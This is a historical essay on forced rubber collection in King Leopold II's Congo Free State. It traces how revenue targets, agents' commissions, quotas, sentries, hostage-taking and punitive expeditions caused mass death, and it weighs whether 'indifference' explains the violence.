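# Indifference and mass death in the Congo Free State's rubber trade

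## The Congo Free State and the rubber boom

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State, in Central Africa, as his personal possession from 1885 until Belgium annexed it in 1908. It covered about 2.3 million square kilometres, roughly the territory of today's Democratic Republic of the Congo. Leopold badly needed money from the territory, and from the early 1890s the state and the private companies it licensed forced the inhabitants to collect wild rubber. The population fell by somewhere between one and ten million people, although no policy aimed at exterminating anyone.

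### Recognition at Berlin

Belgium had no colonies in the 1870s, and its governments did not want any, but Leopold did. In 1876 he brought explorers and geographers to Brussels and set up the International African Association, whose stated aim was to bring "civilization" to the region, with himself as chairman. He then hired Henry Morton Stanley, the Welsh-American explorer who had just crossed the Congo basin. Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley built a road from the lower Congo to the navigable upper river and collected treaties from local chiefs. The treaties gave Leopold rights over the chiefs' land, and the chiefs signed with a cross, generally without understanding the text. A later body, the International Association of the Congo, held these claims and asked foreign governments to recognise it as a state.

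Leopold offered each government something different. He promised British merchants favourable terms and told Bismarck, the German chancellor, that German traders would be as welcome as any others. He gave France the first option to buy the territory if he ever had to sell. In Washington his envoy presented the Association as a disinterested humanitarian body, and in April 1884 the United States became the first country to recognise its claim. Britain, France and Germany accepted Leopold's interest in the Congo partly to avoid a conflict with one another (Lowes and Montero, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, 2021).

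Fourteen states met at the Berlin Conference from November 1884 to February 1885 to agree rules for trade and for claiming territory in Africa. They consulted no African representatives, as the German Federal Foreign Office notes in *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*. The governments agreed to recognize Leopold's state at a side event, so the recognition does not appear in the treaty.

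The treaty did, however, bind whoever ruled the Congo basin. The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* granted all nations complete freedom of trade there (Article 1), exempted imports from duty for at least twenty years (Article 4), and barred any ruling power from granting a monopoly in matters of trade (Article 5). In Article 6 the powers promised "to watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and to care for their moral and material well-being. But the treaty provided no one to enforce these terms. Article 8 had an international commission supervise them only in areas where no power was sovereign. Once Leopold was sovereign, the commission could take up a dispute only if the governments concerned agreed to submit it.

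Leopold also answered to no parliament for his rule in the Congo. In April 1885 the Belgian chambers authorised him to become head of the new state in a "personal union", meaning that the two countries would share only a monarch. The Belgian government assured members that the arrangement would bring Belgium no financial or military burden, but it also left the Congo outside the control of the one elected body that might have questioned what he was doing. In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional king whose acts needed a minister's signature. In the Congo, which he never visited, he made law by decree, and the heads of his three departments, who worked in Brussels, carried out his wishes or resigned.

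### Near-bankruptcy

By 1885 Leopold had spent 11.5 million francs on the project, according to *The trouble with tariffs* (De Roo, 2015), a study of the Free State's customs policy. Since the Berlin treaty ruled out import duties, his administration turned to export duties. The trading houses protested that producers would sell in Portuguese territory instead, and officials twice postponed the new tax. In 1887 they exempted all exports from the Upper Congo, which was nearly the whole country, because they feared traders would take their ivory and rubber across the river to the French side.

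In 1889 Edmond van Eetvelde, the king's main adviser on the Congo, reported that the state collected about 200,000 francs a year and that the king added 920,000 of his own, which still left a deficit of 2 million. Customs therefore covered about one-sixteenth of the state's spending. Such internal papers are better evidence than the official accounts, because the Free State published only a few budgets, which De Roo considers far from reliable, and Leopold ordered the budgetary records destroyed in 1906.

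Belgium rescued Leopold with a loan of 25 million francs, spread over ten years. If he had not put the colony's finances in order by 1900, Belgium would take it over. A parliamentary report from April 1892, t'Kint de Roodenbeke's *Budget des recettes et des dépenses extraordinaires pour l'exercice 1892*, lists that year's instalment of 2 million francs and a request for permission to sell the Free State 6,000 old muskets at about ten francs apiece. The report also thanks the king for his persevering efforts and expresses hope that Belgian industry will find markets in the Congo. As a creditor, Parliament had an interest in being repaid, but it had no vote on how Leopold governed the Free State.

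Van Eetvelde advised waiting for a railway around the rapids of the lower river, which would let exports grow, but Leopold did not want to wait. In 1890 he taxed the Upper Congo's exports against the warnings of his own officials, and he used an international conference against the slave trade to win permission for import duties. These measures were not enough. De Roo (2017), in *Taxation in the Congo Free State, an exceptional case?*, describes a vast, thinly populated and inaccessible territory that was expensive to rule and hard to tax. This difficulty was common to colonial governments in Africa, and he finds many similarities between Leopold's ways of raising revenue and those of the British, French and Portuguese.

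The air-filled tyre changed the king's prospects. John Boyd Dunlop devised it for bicycles in the late 1880s, carmakers soon adopted it, and demand for rubber rose steeply. Harms (1975), in *The end of red rubber*, dates the African rubber boom to the years from 1890 to 1913 and argues that the world market determined its broad outlines. Rubber grew wild in the forests of the upper Congo, and it suited a ruler without capital unusually well. Labour was the only thing needed in quantity to collect it. As Lowes and Montero point out, the work took almost no equipment and no training, and the rivers already served as roads.

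### The domain decrees and the concessions

Leopold first secured the rubber by law. Decrees of 1891 and 1892 declared that "vacant" land, and everything growing on it, belonged to the state. Vacant meant any land without a dwelling or a cultivated plot, including forests where villagers had always hunted and gathered. This rule, the domain system, covered most of the country.

A second principle secured the labour. The administration presented forced work as a tax, reasoning that colonised people should pay for their own government and would have to pay in kind where no money circulated. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, argues that the two principles together turned much of the country, in law, into one enormous plantation whose inhabitants had to harvest for its owner. They also shut out competitors, because a villager who sold rubber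 from the domain to a merchant was now selling state property. Lowes and Montero call the decrees contrary to the spirit of the Berlin agreement, which seems fair, since the treaty forbade trade monopolies and Leopold had arranged to own the goods before any trade took place. European merchants protested, and Roes traces the later humanitarian campaign to their complaints.

The decrees left a map with several kinds of territory on it, which Lowes and Montero describe as follows.

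| Part of the territory | Who could take the rubber |
|---|---|
| State domain (*domaine privé*) | State officials, for the treasury |
| Concessions within the state domain | Private companies, which paid the state a share of profits |
| Crown Domain (*domaine de la couronne*), also within the state domain | The king, as his private land |
| "Closed area", for settlement later | Mostly the Katanga Company, whose region produced copper more than rubber |
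| Free-trade zone | Traders of any nationality; in the Kasai region, only until 1902 |

The Crown Domain alone covered about 260,000 square kilometres, more than eight times the area of Belgium. A concession company was a private firm with the sole right to take rubber and other forest products from a region, and with police powers over its people. The two largest rubber concessions, both in the north, date from 1892. The Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company, or Abir, received the basin of the Lopori and Maringa rivers for thirty years, and Anversoise received the Mongala river basin for fifty. The contracts used rivers as boundaries because Europeans had not yet mapped most of the interior. The companies' agents went round the villages counting the men only after the companies had set up their posts. Abir's contract also promised the company help from the state's district commissioner but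 left it with the risk of the venture.

In return, the state took 2 per cent of profits, according to Lowes and Montero, who add that Leopold himself held a majority stake in both firms. Roes writes that the state kept a large financial interest. These accounts differ less than they seem to, since De Roo notes that the colony's treasury and the king's fortune were the same.

Belgium's financial establishment backed the large, capital-intensive ventures in the Congo Free State from the start. Deloof (2026), in *Belgian financial elites and destructive entrepreneurship in King Leopold's Congo free state*, traced the directors who sat on the boards of both companies active in the Free State and Belgian banks listed in Brussels. Nearly every major financial firm, including the Société Générale de Belgique, had at least two such directors on its board. The companies active in the Free State were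 nonetheless few, and they made up only a small part of the Belgian economy.

### Few officials and a large army

The state granted concessions to save money, because it could not have exploited its domain alone. It had between 700 and 1,500 administrative staff throughout the period. Even the higher figure meant only one official for about 1,560 square kilometres, roughly the size of Greater London. In 1900 only some 3,000 Europeans of any occupation lived in the country, and a company post typically had one or two European agents. Officials clustered in scattered stations along the rivers. Beyond these stations, Roes explains, the state usually had to lend its authority to local rulers and to mercenaries whom it relabelled as chiefs.

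Leopold founded the state's army, the Force Publique, in 1885, and its first commander, the Belgian captain Léon Roget, arrived the next year to build it up. Its officers were all European, mostly Belgians on leave from their regiments, along with Scandinavians, Italians, Swiss and others who came for pay or adventure. The ordinary soldiers, all African, came at first from Zanzibar and West Africa, but the state increasingly recruited within the Congo, often by force. For several years it relied heavily on "liberated" slaves, in practice prisoners of war from the eastern campaigns, because they were cheap. At the end of 1891 the force had 120 European officers and sergeants and 3,500 soldiers. By 1900 it had 19,000 men.

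The Force Publique fought Swahili and Arab slave traders for control of the east between 1892 and 1894, put down revolts, and suffered several serious mutinies of its own. The state supplied its columns poorly or not at all, so they lived off the villages along their route. Later it also enforced rubber deliveries, alongside the companies' own armed guards. Because the state had few clerks and many soldiers, it had few options besides force when people refused to work.

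### Collecting vine rubber

People had good reason to refuse. Most Congolese rubber came from *Landolphia*, a wild forest vine that a careless cut easily damages, whereas Brazilian rubber came from a tree that workers could tap repeatedly. The collector had to find a vine, slash it and gather the latex, its milky sap. He commonly dried the latex by smearing it over his body. When it had hardened he pulled it off, and his hair came away with it.

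Reaching the vines was harder than collecting the rubber. Arthur Conan Doyle (1909), in *The Crime of the Congo*, quotes the report of a Commission of Inquiry that Leopold himself had appointed in 1904. The commissioners thought rubber work "in itself is not particularly painful". They attributed the dislike of it to the exhaustion of the vines near the villages. In most cases a man had to march for one or two days every fortnight to reach a part of the forest with enough vines, and then stay there for days. Conan Doyle was campaigning against the regime, but he was quoting the king's own investigators, who had little motive to exaggerate. Lowes and Montero report that men in Baringa, in Abir's territory, spent around ten of every fourteen days in the forest. A man who was away that long could not clear fields, hunt or fish for his family.

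Africans were willing to collect rubber if the price was high enough. Across the border in the Portuguese Congo, where trade was free, high prices led African harvesters and traders to bring in as much as they could. In the Free State's domain, the only lawful buyer set a low price. Leopold could have obtained rubber by paying harvesters enough to make the work worthwhile, but that would have used up much of the revenue he wanted from it. The state and the companies therefore used force, assigning each man a weight of rubber to deliver and punishing those who fell short.

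### Indifference and hatred

The method worked financially. Roes notes that sizeable surpluses had replaced the deficits by the turn of the century. The deaths brought the treasury nothing, and on that basis the regime is commonly said to have killed through indifference rather than hatred. Whether that is right depends on what "indifference" and "hatred" mean.

Indifference is pursuing a goal without giving weight to the harm done to others, whether or not the harm is known. A driver who is late for work and speeds through a puddle, soaking the people at a bus stop, is indifferent to them even if he saw them. Hatred is wanting a group to suffer or disappear as an end in itself, as when a man smashes the windows of an immigrant family from whom he has nothing to gain. An optimizer is a person, institution or machine that selects actions by how well they advance a measured goal. A satellite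 navigation system is a simple example. It compares routes by travel time and returns the quickest, without taking into account whether children cross the road at a primary school along the way.

On these definitions, proof that Leopold knew about the killing would not refute the thesis, since a person can know of a harm and give it no weight. The thesis would be much weaker if there were evidence that people in the regime kept killing when it lost them rubber, and did so because they wanted the victims dead. Roes objects to accounts that explain the violence chiefly by the king's character and motives. The evidence may support different conclusions about a monarch in Brussels, a company agent on the Maringa and an armed guard in a village, who may not have shared a state of mind.

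## How a revenue target became a quota for each man

The domain decrees made the rubber state property but did not set an amount that anyone had to deliver. Leopold wanted revenue, and the people who passed his demand down to the villages in Abir's concession turned it into a quota of four kilograms of dry rubber per man per fortnight. Several of them earned more when the weight went up.

### Instructions from Brussels and Boma

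Leopold had expensive plans, including military expeditions to the Nile and monumental building in Belgium. Roes, who regards Leopold's colonialism as more a political project than a hunt for private profit, describes a continuous drive to cut spending and raise income. In December 1892 the king told his Secretary of State to take whatever measures he judged useful or necessary to develop the state domain. Officials took this to mean that they could demand forced labour and give companies the same right.

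Much of the evidence on how they used it comes from the king's own Commission of Inquiry, which reported in 1905. Macalpine's *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry* summarised its findings in English the following year. Macalpine chaired a committee of the Baptist Missionary Society, and in his footnotes he argues the missionaries' case against the regime. Leopold chose the three jurists who wrote the report, one of whom was president of the Free State's appeal court at Boma, the capital. That court had remarked in 1899, and again in 1903, that no law then in force allowed anyone to make the inhabitants work. The state responded in November 1903 with a decree that made the labour tax explicit, about eleven years after officials had begun to collect it.

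At first, the head of each post demanded what he thought fit. Later the district commissioners, who governed the provinces, fixed the rates. Each collector owed 9 kilograms of rubber in the Mongala basin, Anversoise's territory, and 2 to 4 kilograms in parts of the Eastern Province, while people on the lower Congo owed none. Nobody made the agents keep to the official rates. The commissioners of inquiry were not surprised that demands were often excessive, because the men who fixed the tax often received a bonus on the product.

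The government also issued humane instructions. In 1896 it ordered that collectors receive at least the value of their work, and from time to time it sent circulars reminding agents to treat people fairly. In July 1900 the heads of the Brussels departments told the king that the aim was to develop the domain "exclusively by means of voluntary contributions". According to the Commission, the government rarely followed the circulars with stronger measures, and the authorities seldom prosecuted those who ignored them. Officials could also see that the instructions to raise revenue affected their income, while the humane ones did not. The commissioners recommended that the state reserve its favours for agents who had won the people's affection, which suggests that it had not been doing so.

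### The agent's commission

According to *The Crime of the Congo*, about 2,000 white agents collected produce for 150 to 300 francs a month, plus a commission on the rubber. Agents with large returns also earned praise, a better chance of promotion and an earlier passage home.

Abir usually hired agents for three years, at 1,800 francs for the first. An agent also received a 2 per cent commission on the rubber his post produced, which made up most of his earnings. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga earned 16,800 francs in commission, more than nine times the basic salary. The company expected the men it hired to raise their post's output by half a tonne to three tonnes a month, and if a post fell below its target, the agent had to cover the lost profit from his pay. He could raise output by bringing more villages under the post or by increasing what each village owed. Increasing what a village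 owed often meant that women and children had to collect rubber as well.

State officers worked on similar terms. Conan Doyle prints letters from a Lieutenant Tilkens, which the politician Émile Vandervelde had read out in the Belgian parliament. Tilkens told his mother that a superior had congratulated him and said that his report would depend on the quantity of rubber. His post had delivered 360 kilograms in September and 1,500 in October. From January he expected 4,000 a month, which would bring him 500 francs on top of his pay, or 12.5 centimes a kilogram. "Am I not a lucky fellow?" he asked. A year later he wrote to a major that he had been at war in the district for two years, held 152 prisoners and expected a general rising. He called himself "a tool in the hands of my superiors".

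Vandervelde opposed the regime and presumably picked the letters that served him best. Even so, Tilkens is hard to fit into a simple account of indifference. He pitied the people he was driving and said so, and he seems to have felt no hatred for them. But he did not lower his demands, and nothing in his terms of service would have rewarded him for doing so.

Officers earned a bonus on ivory too. In 1895 a Free State captain, Hubert Lothaire, hanged Charles Stokes, a British-born trader, after a summary trial for selling guns. Baron von Marschall, the German foreign secretary, told a British diplomat that the real reason was commercial, because Stokes exported his ivory through East Africa and so deprived Free State officers of the 10 per cent commission they would have earned if it had gone west. Marschall was pursuing a diplomatic quarrel, and his explanation remains unproven. Lothaire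 later became director of Anversoise.

The companies and the state paid agents a commission based on the weight of rubber collected, but agents did not all behave alike. The Commission of Inquiry noted that a reasonable man could obtain a good deal without violence, and that a considerable number of others wanted the largest possible amount in the least possible time.

### Four kilograms a fortnight

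Harms argues that Abir's system was designed to increase production constantly. The company's director at Basankusu had to keep output up and expenses down, and he had a police commander to deal with villages that fell behind. By 1903 Abir ran 49 posts with 58 agents. Lowes and Montero, drawing on Harms's research, explain that the agents at each post counted the men and set a quota of about 4 kilograms of dry rubber per man every two weeks. Rubber loses roughly half its weight in drying, so each man had to bring in about 8 kilograms of fresh rubber.

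At 4 kilograms a fortnight, each man owed 104 kilograms of dry rubber a year, and a village of 100 men owed 10.4 tonnes.

| Abir's rubber, 1897 | Francs per kilogram | Francs per man's yearly quota (104 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the collector | 0.25 | 26.00 |
| Transport | 0.40 | 41.60 |
| Export duty | 0.25 | 26.00 |
| Storage | 0.45 | 46.80 |
| Total of these costs | 1.35 | 140.40 |
| Sale price in Europe | up to 10.00 | up to 1,040.00 |

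The right-hand column gives upper limits, because the four costs leave out the agents' pay and the Commission described the quantity demanded as a maximum that collectors rarely reached. The Commission considered the quantity excessive for that reason. Abir recorded a profit of 2,482,697 francs on 410 tonnes in 1898, which gives a safer figure of about 6 francs a kilogram. At that rate, a man who met his whole quota earned the company some 630 francs a year and received goods that it valued at 26 francs.

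Although the agents counted individual men, the village owed the tax as a whole. The commissioners of inquiry admitted that a tax on individuals would be fairer, but recommended keeping the collective one because drawing up and checking lists of names would burden the agents. The unfairness is clearest in a different tax, the firewood that villages cut for the river steamers. Near Lulonga the state required the same 25 fathoms of wood from groups of 7, 8, 17, 20, 19, 39 and 99 men, so a man in the smallest group owed about fourteen times as much as a man in the largest. Macalpine adds that officials repeatedly failed to lower the demand when a village shrank. If men died, fled or went to prison for falling short, the others had to make up their share, which made them more likely to fall short too.

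### Payment in trade goods

The law required the state and the companies to pay for rubber, and on the upper Congo they paid in goods, at values that district commissioners or company directors set. Roger Casement, the British consul, recorded Abir's rates in 1903: a nine-inch knife, valued at 1.25 francs, for a full basket; a five-inch knife, valued at 0.75 francs, for a less full one; and beads, valued at 0.25 francs, for a small amount. The Commission found that in most local markets such goods were worth far less than their official value, and that sometimes they had no value in the region.

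Collectors could not refuse the goods that agents handed out. In 1908 Casement's successor, Wilfred Thesiger, watched an agent give a hat to one man and an iron hoe-head to another. Each man then owed a number of balls of rubber at the end of the month. If anyone objected, the agent's men threw the article down at his door, and he owed the rubber whether he picked it up or not. Thesiger wrote that agents fixed the totals at "the maximum which the inhabitants are capable of producing".

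The Commission defended low prices in principle, arguing that the forest's produce already belonged to the state and that the collector was entitled to payment only for his labour, like a worker in a European gold mine. Casement's figures for copal, a tree resin used in varnish, show how far these payments fell below its value in Europe. On Lake Tumba he saw ten sacks for which the post had paid one piece of cloth worth about 11 francs. He estimated their value in Europe at 350 francs. In the village of Montaka, 150 householders shared 247 francs a year for their copal, or about 1.64 francs each, the price of a good-sized fowl.

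### Forty hours on paper

The decree of 18 November 1903 looked like a reform. Every able-bodied adult owed the state labour, but the state had to pay at least the local wage and could demand no more than forty hours a month. That limit equalled five eight-hour days a month, or sixty days a year.

Rubber collectors gave far more. The men at Baringa spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest, or some 260 days a year. Not all of that time was work, but even two hours' work a day would have come to 520 hours a year, against a legal limit of 480. The Commission described even longer absences, reporting that a collector could stay in his village for only two or three days before the next term began. With deliveries every fortnight, this means he was away for 24 to 26 days a month. The commissioners called this a flagrant violation of the forty-hour law.

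The decree gave officials a way to evade the limit. District commissioners had to take a census, list by name everyone who owed the tax, and send the lists to the Governor-General, the head of the administration at Boma. But the commissioners could replace the hours with an equivalent quantity of produce. In setting it, they were supposed to allow for the richness of the forest, its distance from the village and the method of collection. The villager then owed the weight on the list, however long it took him to collect. If a commissioner entered 8 kilograms as the equivalent of forty hours, a man who needed two hundred hours to find that much was still recorded as working forty. The Commission wrote that in the immense majority of cases the criterion of time disappeared, and that the "equation" replacing it could vary without limit.

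An honest commissioner could have used the equation to reduce the burden. But in February 1904, three months after the decree, the Governor-General told the district commissioners in a circular that the new law must continuously increase the treasury's resources, not just maintain them. The Commission charitably read this as a call for more taxpayers and a lighter load on each, but it conceded that the circular had prevented commissioners from reducing excessive demands. Many of them confirmed the old rates as the equivalent of forty hours.

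The wage clause gave little protection either. Abir paid 26 francs for a full year's quota, or ten centimes for each of the 260 days away. Workmen at Abir's posts earned about 36.5 francs a year in goods, which is also ten centimes a day. Abir could therefore claim to pay roughly the local wage, because its own low rate set that wage wherever it was the main employer. The decree made the local wage a minimum, but the Governor-General's circular seems to have treated it as a maximum.

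A further decree of June 1906 expressed the tax in money. According to the U.S. State Department's summary, each adult owed between 6 and 24 francs a year, payable monthly in produce or labour, and the forty hours now nominally included transport. The law counted people as adults from the age of sixteen, and its wording included women. The amount of rubber a person owed still depended on the price set for each kilogram. A tax of 24 francs meant 96 kilograms at Abir's 1897 rate of 25 centimes a kilogram, close to the old quota, but less than two kilograms at the 13.5 francs rubber then fetched in Antwerp.

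### Food and porterage

People who owed no rubber still had to provide food and carry loads for the state. Roes explains that government posts had limited funds and so lived off the surrounding country, with officials deciding how much food and labour to take and when. These levies were heaviest on the lower Congo, where there was no rubber tax.

The largest post there was Leopoldville, whose roughly 3,000 soldiers and workmen lived on manioc bread, a loaf of pounded and steamed cassava. The state divided the surrounding country into three rings with outer limits at 30, 43 and 79 kilometres. Each woman owed ten loaves every four, eight or ten days, depending on her ring. The Commission reckoned that a kilogram of bread took an hour to make and that women did four-fifths of the work. It estimated that the levy took a woman about 100 hours a month in the nearest ring, 50 in the middle ring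 and 33 in the outermost. Women close to Leopoldville were therefore working two and a half times the legal maximum before they cooked for their own families. Those farther out spent less time making bread but had to deliver it, and some travelled 150 kilometres with a load worth 1.50 francs. The bread kept badly, so nobody could make it in advance.

The payments were so low that some people lost money by delivering. Macalpine, relying on missionaries' reports, says that a woman in Lukolela received five brass rods, the local currency, for the bread she delivered each week. If she needed to buy the same amount back from state employees who had more than they could eat, she paid twenty-five. In the Upoto district, the village of Bopoto had to deliver 500 sticks of dried fish a week at one rod each. In bad weeks it bought fish from its neighbours at fifteen to twenty rods a stick to meet its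 quota.

The Commission judged porterage, the carrying of loads on people's heads and backs, to be the heaviest forced labour. Pack animals did not survive, so people carried everything on foot away from the rivers and the few railways. In the Eastern Province and on the Kasai–Katanga route, the loads were enormous and the inhabitants few, so the same people carried again and again, with little food along the way. Magistrates told the Commission that porterage threatened these populations with partial destruction. According to Tilkens, one steamer's cargo required 1,500 porters for an eight-day march. He expected hunger and weariness to kill many of them, and he put chiefs in chains until they produced one or two hundred men each.

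Much of this labour was wasted. The commissioners proposed that collectors go to the forest once every three months instead of every fortnight, since they spent most of their time walking. They also noted with surprise that after twenty-five years of European presence people still made manioc bread in the same slow way, and that nobody had given the fishermen better tackle. The posts had no financial reason to save workers' time, because they paid for loaves, fish and rubber rather than for hours worked.

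### The money, and what the accounts left out

The state collected about 200,000 francs in 1889 and budgeted for about 26 million in 1900. Harms notes that the 1900 total included a 2 million advance from the Belgian treasury, a million from Leopold and 700,000 francs from the Crown Domain, which leaves a little over 22 million from other sources. The historian Jean Stengers has shown that actual revenue generally exceeded these estimates.

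Abir made a profit of 131,340 francs over its first two years, and nearly nineteen times as much in 1898 alone. That year it moved its legal seat to the Free State, beyond the reach of Belgian taxes and company law, and the state held half of the new firm's 2,000 shares. The dividend for 1900 was 2,100 francs a share, so the state received 2.1 million francs. Harms adds the 2 per cent tax on profits and an export duty of 50 centimes per kilogram, bringing the total to almost 2.6 million francs, about a tenth of the state's budget. Any official who restrained Abir would have reduced his own government's income.

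The king's private land did even better. Félicien Cattier, a professor at the University of Brussels, estimated in 1906 that the Crown Domain had yielded at least 70 million francs in ten years. Its accounts were secret, so he worked partly from property records, and he traced purchases worth more than 18 million in the two Belgian districts he could afford to search. He also cited spending on the palace at Laeken, which was to cost 30 million when complete, and on the triumphal arch in Brussels. By his estimate, the domain earned an average of 7 million a year, ten times what it contributed to the 1900 budget. The Commission of Inquiry nevertheless accepted that the Free State's budget "balances with difficulty" and that any reform costing money would have to be gradual.

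None of these accounts included the value of unpaid labour. Other colonial powers left it out as well. *Financing the African Colonial State*, a study of French Africa, estimated a minimum value for compulsory labour and found that it was the largest part of early colonial budgets in most places, although the usual revenue figures omitted it. In the Free State, the missing items would include the days collectors spent on the forest paths, the hours women spent making bread for the garrisons, and the crops families did not plant in the meantime. Abir did bear part of the cost of the vines its collectors destroyed. From 1896 the state made it plant 150 new vines or trees for every tonne of rubber it exported, but the company faced no corresponding charge for villagers who died.

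## Sentries, hostages and the counting of hands

A quota alone was not enough to get men into the forest. Once a man had left his village to look for vines, nobody could watch him work as a foreman can in a factory. Abir's 58 agents covered the basins of two rivers, each some 350 miles long, and generally saw the rubber only when it was brought to them for weighing.

Roes traces much of the regime's violence to this difficulty, which the state's small staff and scattered population made worse. Officials also lacked the milder pressures available to employers in Europe. People who grew their own food did not need wages, and those who disliked the tax could move away. The state and the companies therefore borrowed and intensified the methods of the slave traders in the eastern Congo. Roes adds that later forced cotton growing was just as coercive but did not produce the same violence, so compulsion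 alone cannot explain it. One difference may be that cotton grew in fixed fields, which inspectors could find.

Agents could not control a collector in the forest, but they could reach the wife, chief, house and crops he left behind.

### Sentries in the villages

A sentry was an armed African guard whom a company or the state posted in a village to make sure the village met its quota. His official duties were to remind people of their obligations, stop them from cutting down vines and walk with them to the post on delivery day. Harms found that Abir's sentries were often former slaves, lived in luxury at the villagers' expense, and flogged, imprisoned or shot people who fell behind. Agents also appointed some men from the village, known as *capitas*. According to Macalpine's abstract, the Commission of Inquiry considered the sentries from outside far more harmful, because they had no reason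 to be careful with the people around them.

Casement, the British consul, spent two and a half months on the upper river in 1903, and the British government published his report the next year. He estimated that the country had at least 10,000 sentries. In one village he found two of them in complete control. They worked for La Lulanga, a trading company that operated just outside Abir's concession and posted armed guards although it had no legal police powers. When Casement asked the chief whether his people fished in the river, a sentry interrupted to say they had no time because they had to get rubber.

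Sentries also used violence to protect their own income. People from another village told Casement that two of their men had carried the fortnight's rubber straight to La Lulanga's post without first showing it to the sentry and paying him a commission. While they were away, the sentry shot two villagers dead. He tied a man and a boy to trees, shot them in the arms and demanded 2,000 brass rods, worth 100 francs, to release them. By the villagers' account, the company's director refused to come and look. The company gained nothing from the killings, because it already had its rubber.

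At Baringa, several chiefs brought the Commission bundles of rods, each rod representing a person the sentries had killed. One chief counted 120 murders in his village in recent years. The commissioners were unsure how far to trust this tally, but Abir's own director gave them a document showing that villagers had killed or wounded 142 of the company's sentries in the first seven months of 1905. The commissioners thought most of these attacks were reprisals. The director told them that the sentry was a necessary evil. Macalpine points out that the Commission gave no figure for the villagers the company's agents killed or captured in return.

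The law hardly reached these places. No magistrate lived in Abir's concession, and the nearest court to the post at Bongandanga was 270 miles away at Coquilhatville. Magistrates had gone there to investigate complaints only three times. They had to travel on the company's steamers, and sometimes they stayed with the men they were investigating. Casement met a man whom an Abir sentry had shot in the thigh while killing the man's friend. The authorities had removed the sentry from the district, but he had returned and was free. The wounded man still had to hunt for the post, and he had recently spent six weeks in prison for failing to bring meat.

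Some of the men who enforced the tax had suffered from it themselves. A Force Publique soldier guarding a village near Coquilhatville told Casement that he was serving a third term because the rubber tax had made life in his own village impossible. He preferred "to be with the hunters rather than with the hunted". He described only a wish to be safe, and no hatred of the villagers or interest in the state's revenue.

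### The chicotte

The usual punishment for an individual was the chicotte, a whip of dried hippopotamus hide. The American writer Adam Hochschild reports in his history of the regime that more than 25 strokes could leave a person unconscious and that a hundred or more were often fatal.

Government instructions published in 1896 reserved military punishments for soldiers and forbade agents to use them even on rebels. The heads of posts flogged collectors anyway. Traders on the Lulonga were still routinely using the whip when the Commission arrived, and they admitted it. Around Lake Tumba, men showed Casement fresh weals that they said were punishment for delivering baskets or food late. A boy of about fifteen had scars across his thighs from being punished for a shortage.

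The official in charge there told Casement that he had given up flogging some months earlier and now imprisoned people instead. He locked up one man for every ten rations of fish that a village failed to deliver. A village that owed 200 rations and brought 180 therefore lost two men, whatever its excuse, and had fewer people to catch the next week's fish. The men he locked up were often not the ones who had fallen short.

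Some floggings had nothing to do with production. The Belgian magistrate Stanislas Lefranc watched soldiers at Leopoldville give some thirty children 25 strokes each because they had supposedly laughed in the presence of a white man. Several were only seven or eight years old. His superiors mocked his protests. Indifference does not explain this flogging well, since a man who punishes laughter cares how the people around him behave. It looks more like a demand for submission than a wish to kill the children.

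### Hostages

In the village where the two sentries were in charge, Casement found them guarding fifteen women in an open shed. Five had babies at the breast and three were about to give birth. The senior sentry said he was holding eleven of them until their husbands brought in enough rubber. When Casement asked why he did not seize the men instead, the sentry replied that captive men could not collect rubber, whereas husbands who wanted their wives back brought it quickly and at full weight. If the rubber was short on the next market day, the women remained captive. At night the sentries tied them together by the neck or the ankle.

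Abir's agent at Bongandanga gave the same reason for seizing women when food was late. During Casement's stay, guards brought in fifteen wives whose husbands owed antelope or other meat. One husband carried his infant daughter to the mission because she had fallen seriously ill without her mother and he could not feed her. A missionary persuaded the agent to release the woman. The agent had promised Casement some of the overdue meat, and half an antelope arrived on his steamer.

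The Commission stated that the government had long since banned taking women hostage but had failed to stop it. The authorities in Brussels denied that it happened. Yet the administration supplied every station with a manual that, according to Hochschild, included instructions on taking hostages to put pressure on chiefs. The manual undermines the Commission's account that men in the field ignored a sound rule, because the administration was telling them how to break it.

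The state's judges had already assigned some of the blame higher up. In 1901 the appeal court at Boma heard the case of a man from Lagos who worked for Anversoise and had illegally imprisoned women at his post. He told Casement that more than a hundred women and children had starved to death in his custody, and he blamed superiors who had ordered the arrests and sent him no food. The court found him guilty but reduced his sentence, partly because the heads of the company had led agents to disregard "the rights, property, and lives of the natives". That wording is close to a definition of indifference. The judges also considered that some government officials had tolerated the detention of women. Two and a half years later, Casement found Abir and La Lulanga detaining women too.

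Agents also locked up chiefs. Harms found that one Abir post held 44 of them in July 1902. Posts often made imprisoned chiefs do menial work, which the Commission noted weakened or destroyed their authority. Near Bongandanga, Abir's men arrested a chief because someone else in his town had not brought antelope meat. They let him go after six weeks, when he was too weak to walk the two miles home. He collapsed on the way and died early the next morning.

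The prisons killed many people. Harms found that the posts at Bongandanga and Mompono each recorded three to ten prisoner deaths a day in 1899. Macalpine quotes a missionary, Somerville Gilchrist, who saw the prison at Mompono, a low round hut crowded with starving women, girls and boys. One woman told him she had given birth two days earlier and had been given nothing to eat. The Commission concluded that prisoners had often lacked necessities and that many had died, although witnesses had assured it that posts did not treat prisoners badly.

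These deaths were not part of the method, since a dead hostage was useless to an agent, but hostages were easy to replace. When a village failed to bring meat and blamed heavy rain, the agent at Bongandanga told Casement that he would have to send out and catch women that night.

Abir deported people who went on resisting. Harms identified at least three labour camps, including one on the upper Maringa and another on the upper Lopori. In one town, people gave Casement the names of men the company had sent about eighteen months earlier to a post 340 miles away by water. Three had died there and only two had come back.

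### Punitive expeditions

If a whole village refused to deliver, or fled, the state or the company sent armed men. According to Harms, each Abir post had about eighty men with modern Albini rifles, although the rules that the Commission cited allowed only 25 such rifles per post. The state also kept a larger force at Basankusu, which could reach any part of the concession by steamer within a few days. Officials called these operations *promenades*, or "walks", and Roes notes that state records seldom mention the people who died in them.

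The Commission described a typical expedition, which began with a vague order to the commander, such as to "recall the natives to their duty". The villagers generally ran away before he arrived. His soldiers then occupied the village or its fields and waited for hunger to bring people back, alone or in small groups. They arrested those who returned and made them find the chief, who promised that the village would meet future demands. If people stayed away too long, the commander sent patrols into the forest to bring in anyone they met. Most of the murders that witnesses blamed on state soldiers took place on these patrols. The government forbade patrols without a white officer, but its officers often sent them anyway.

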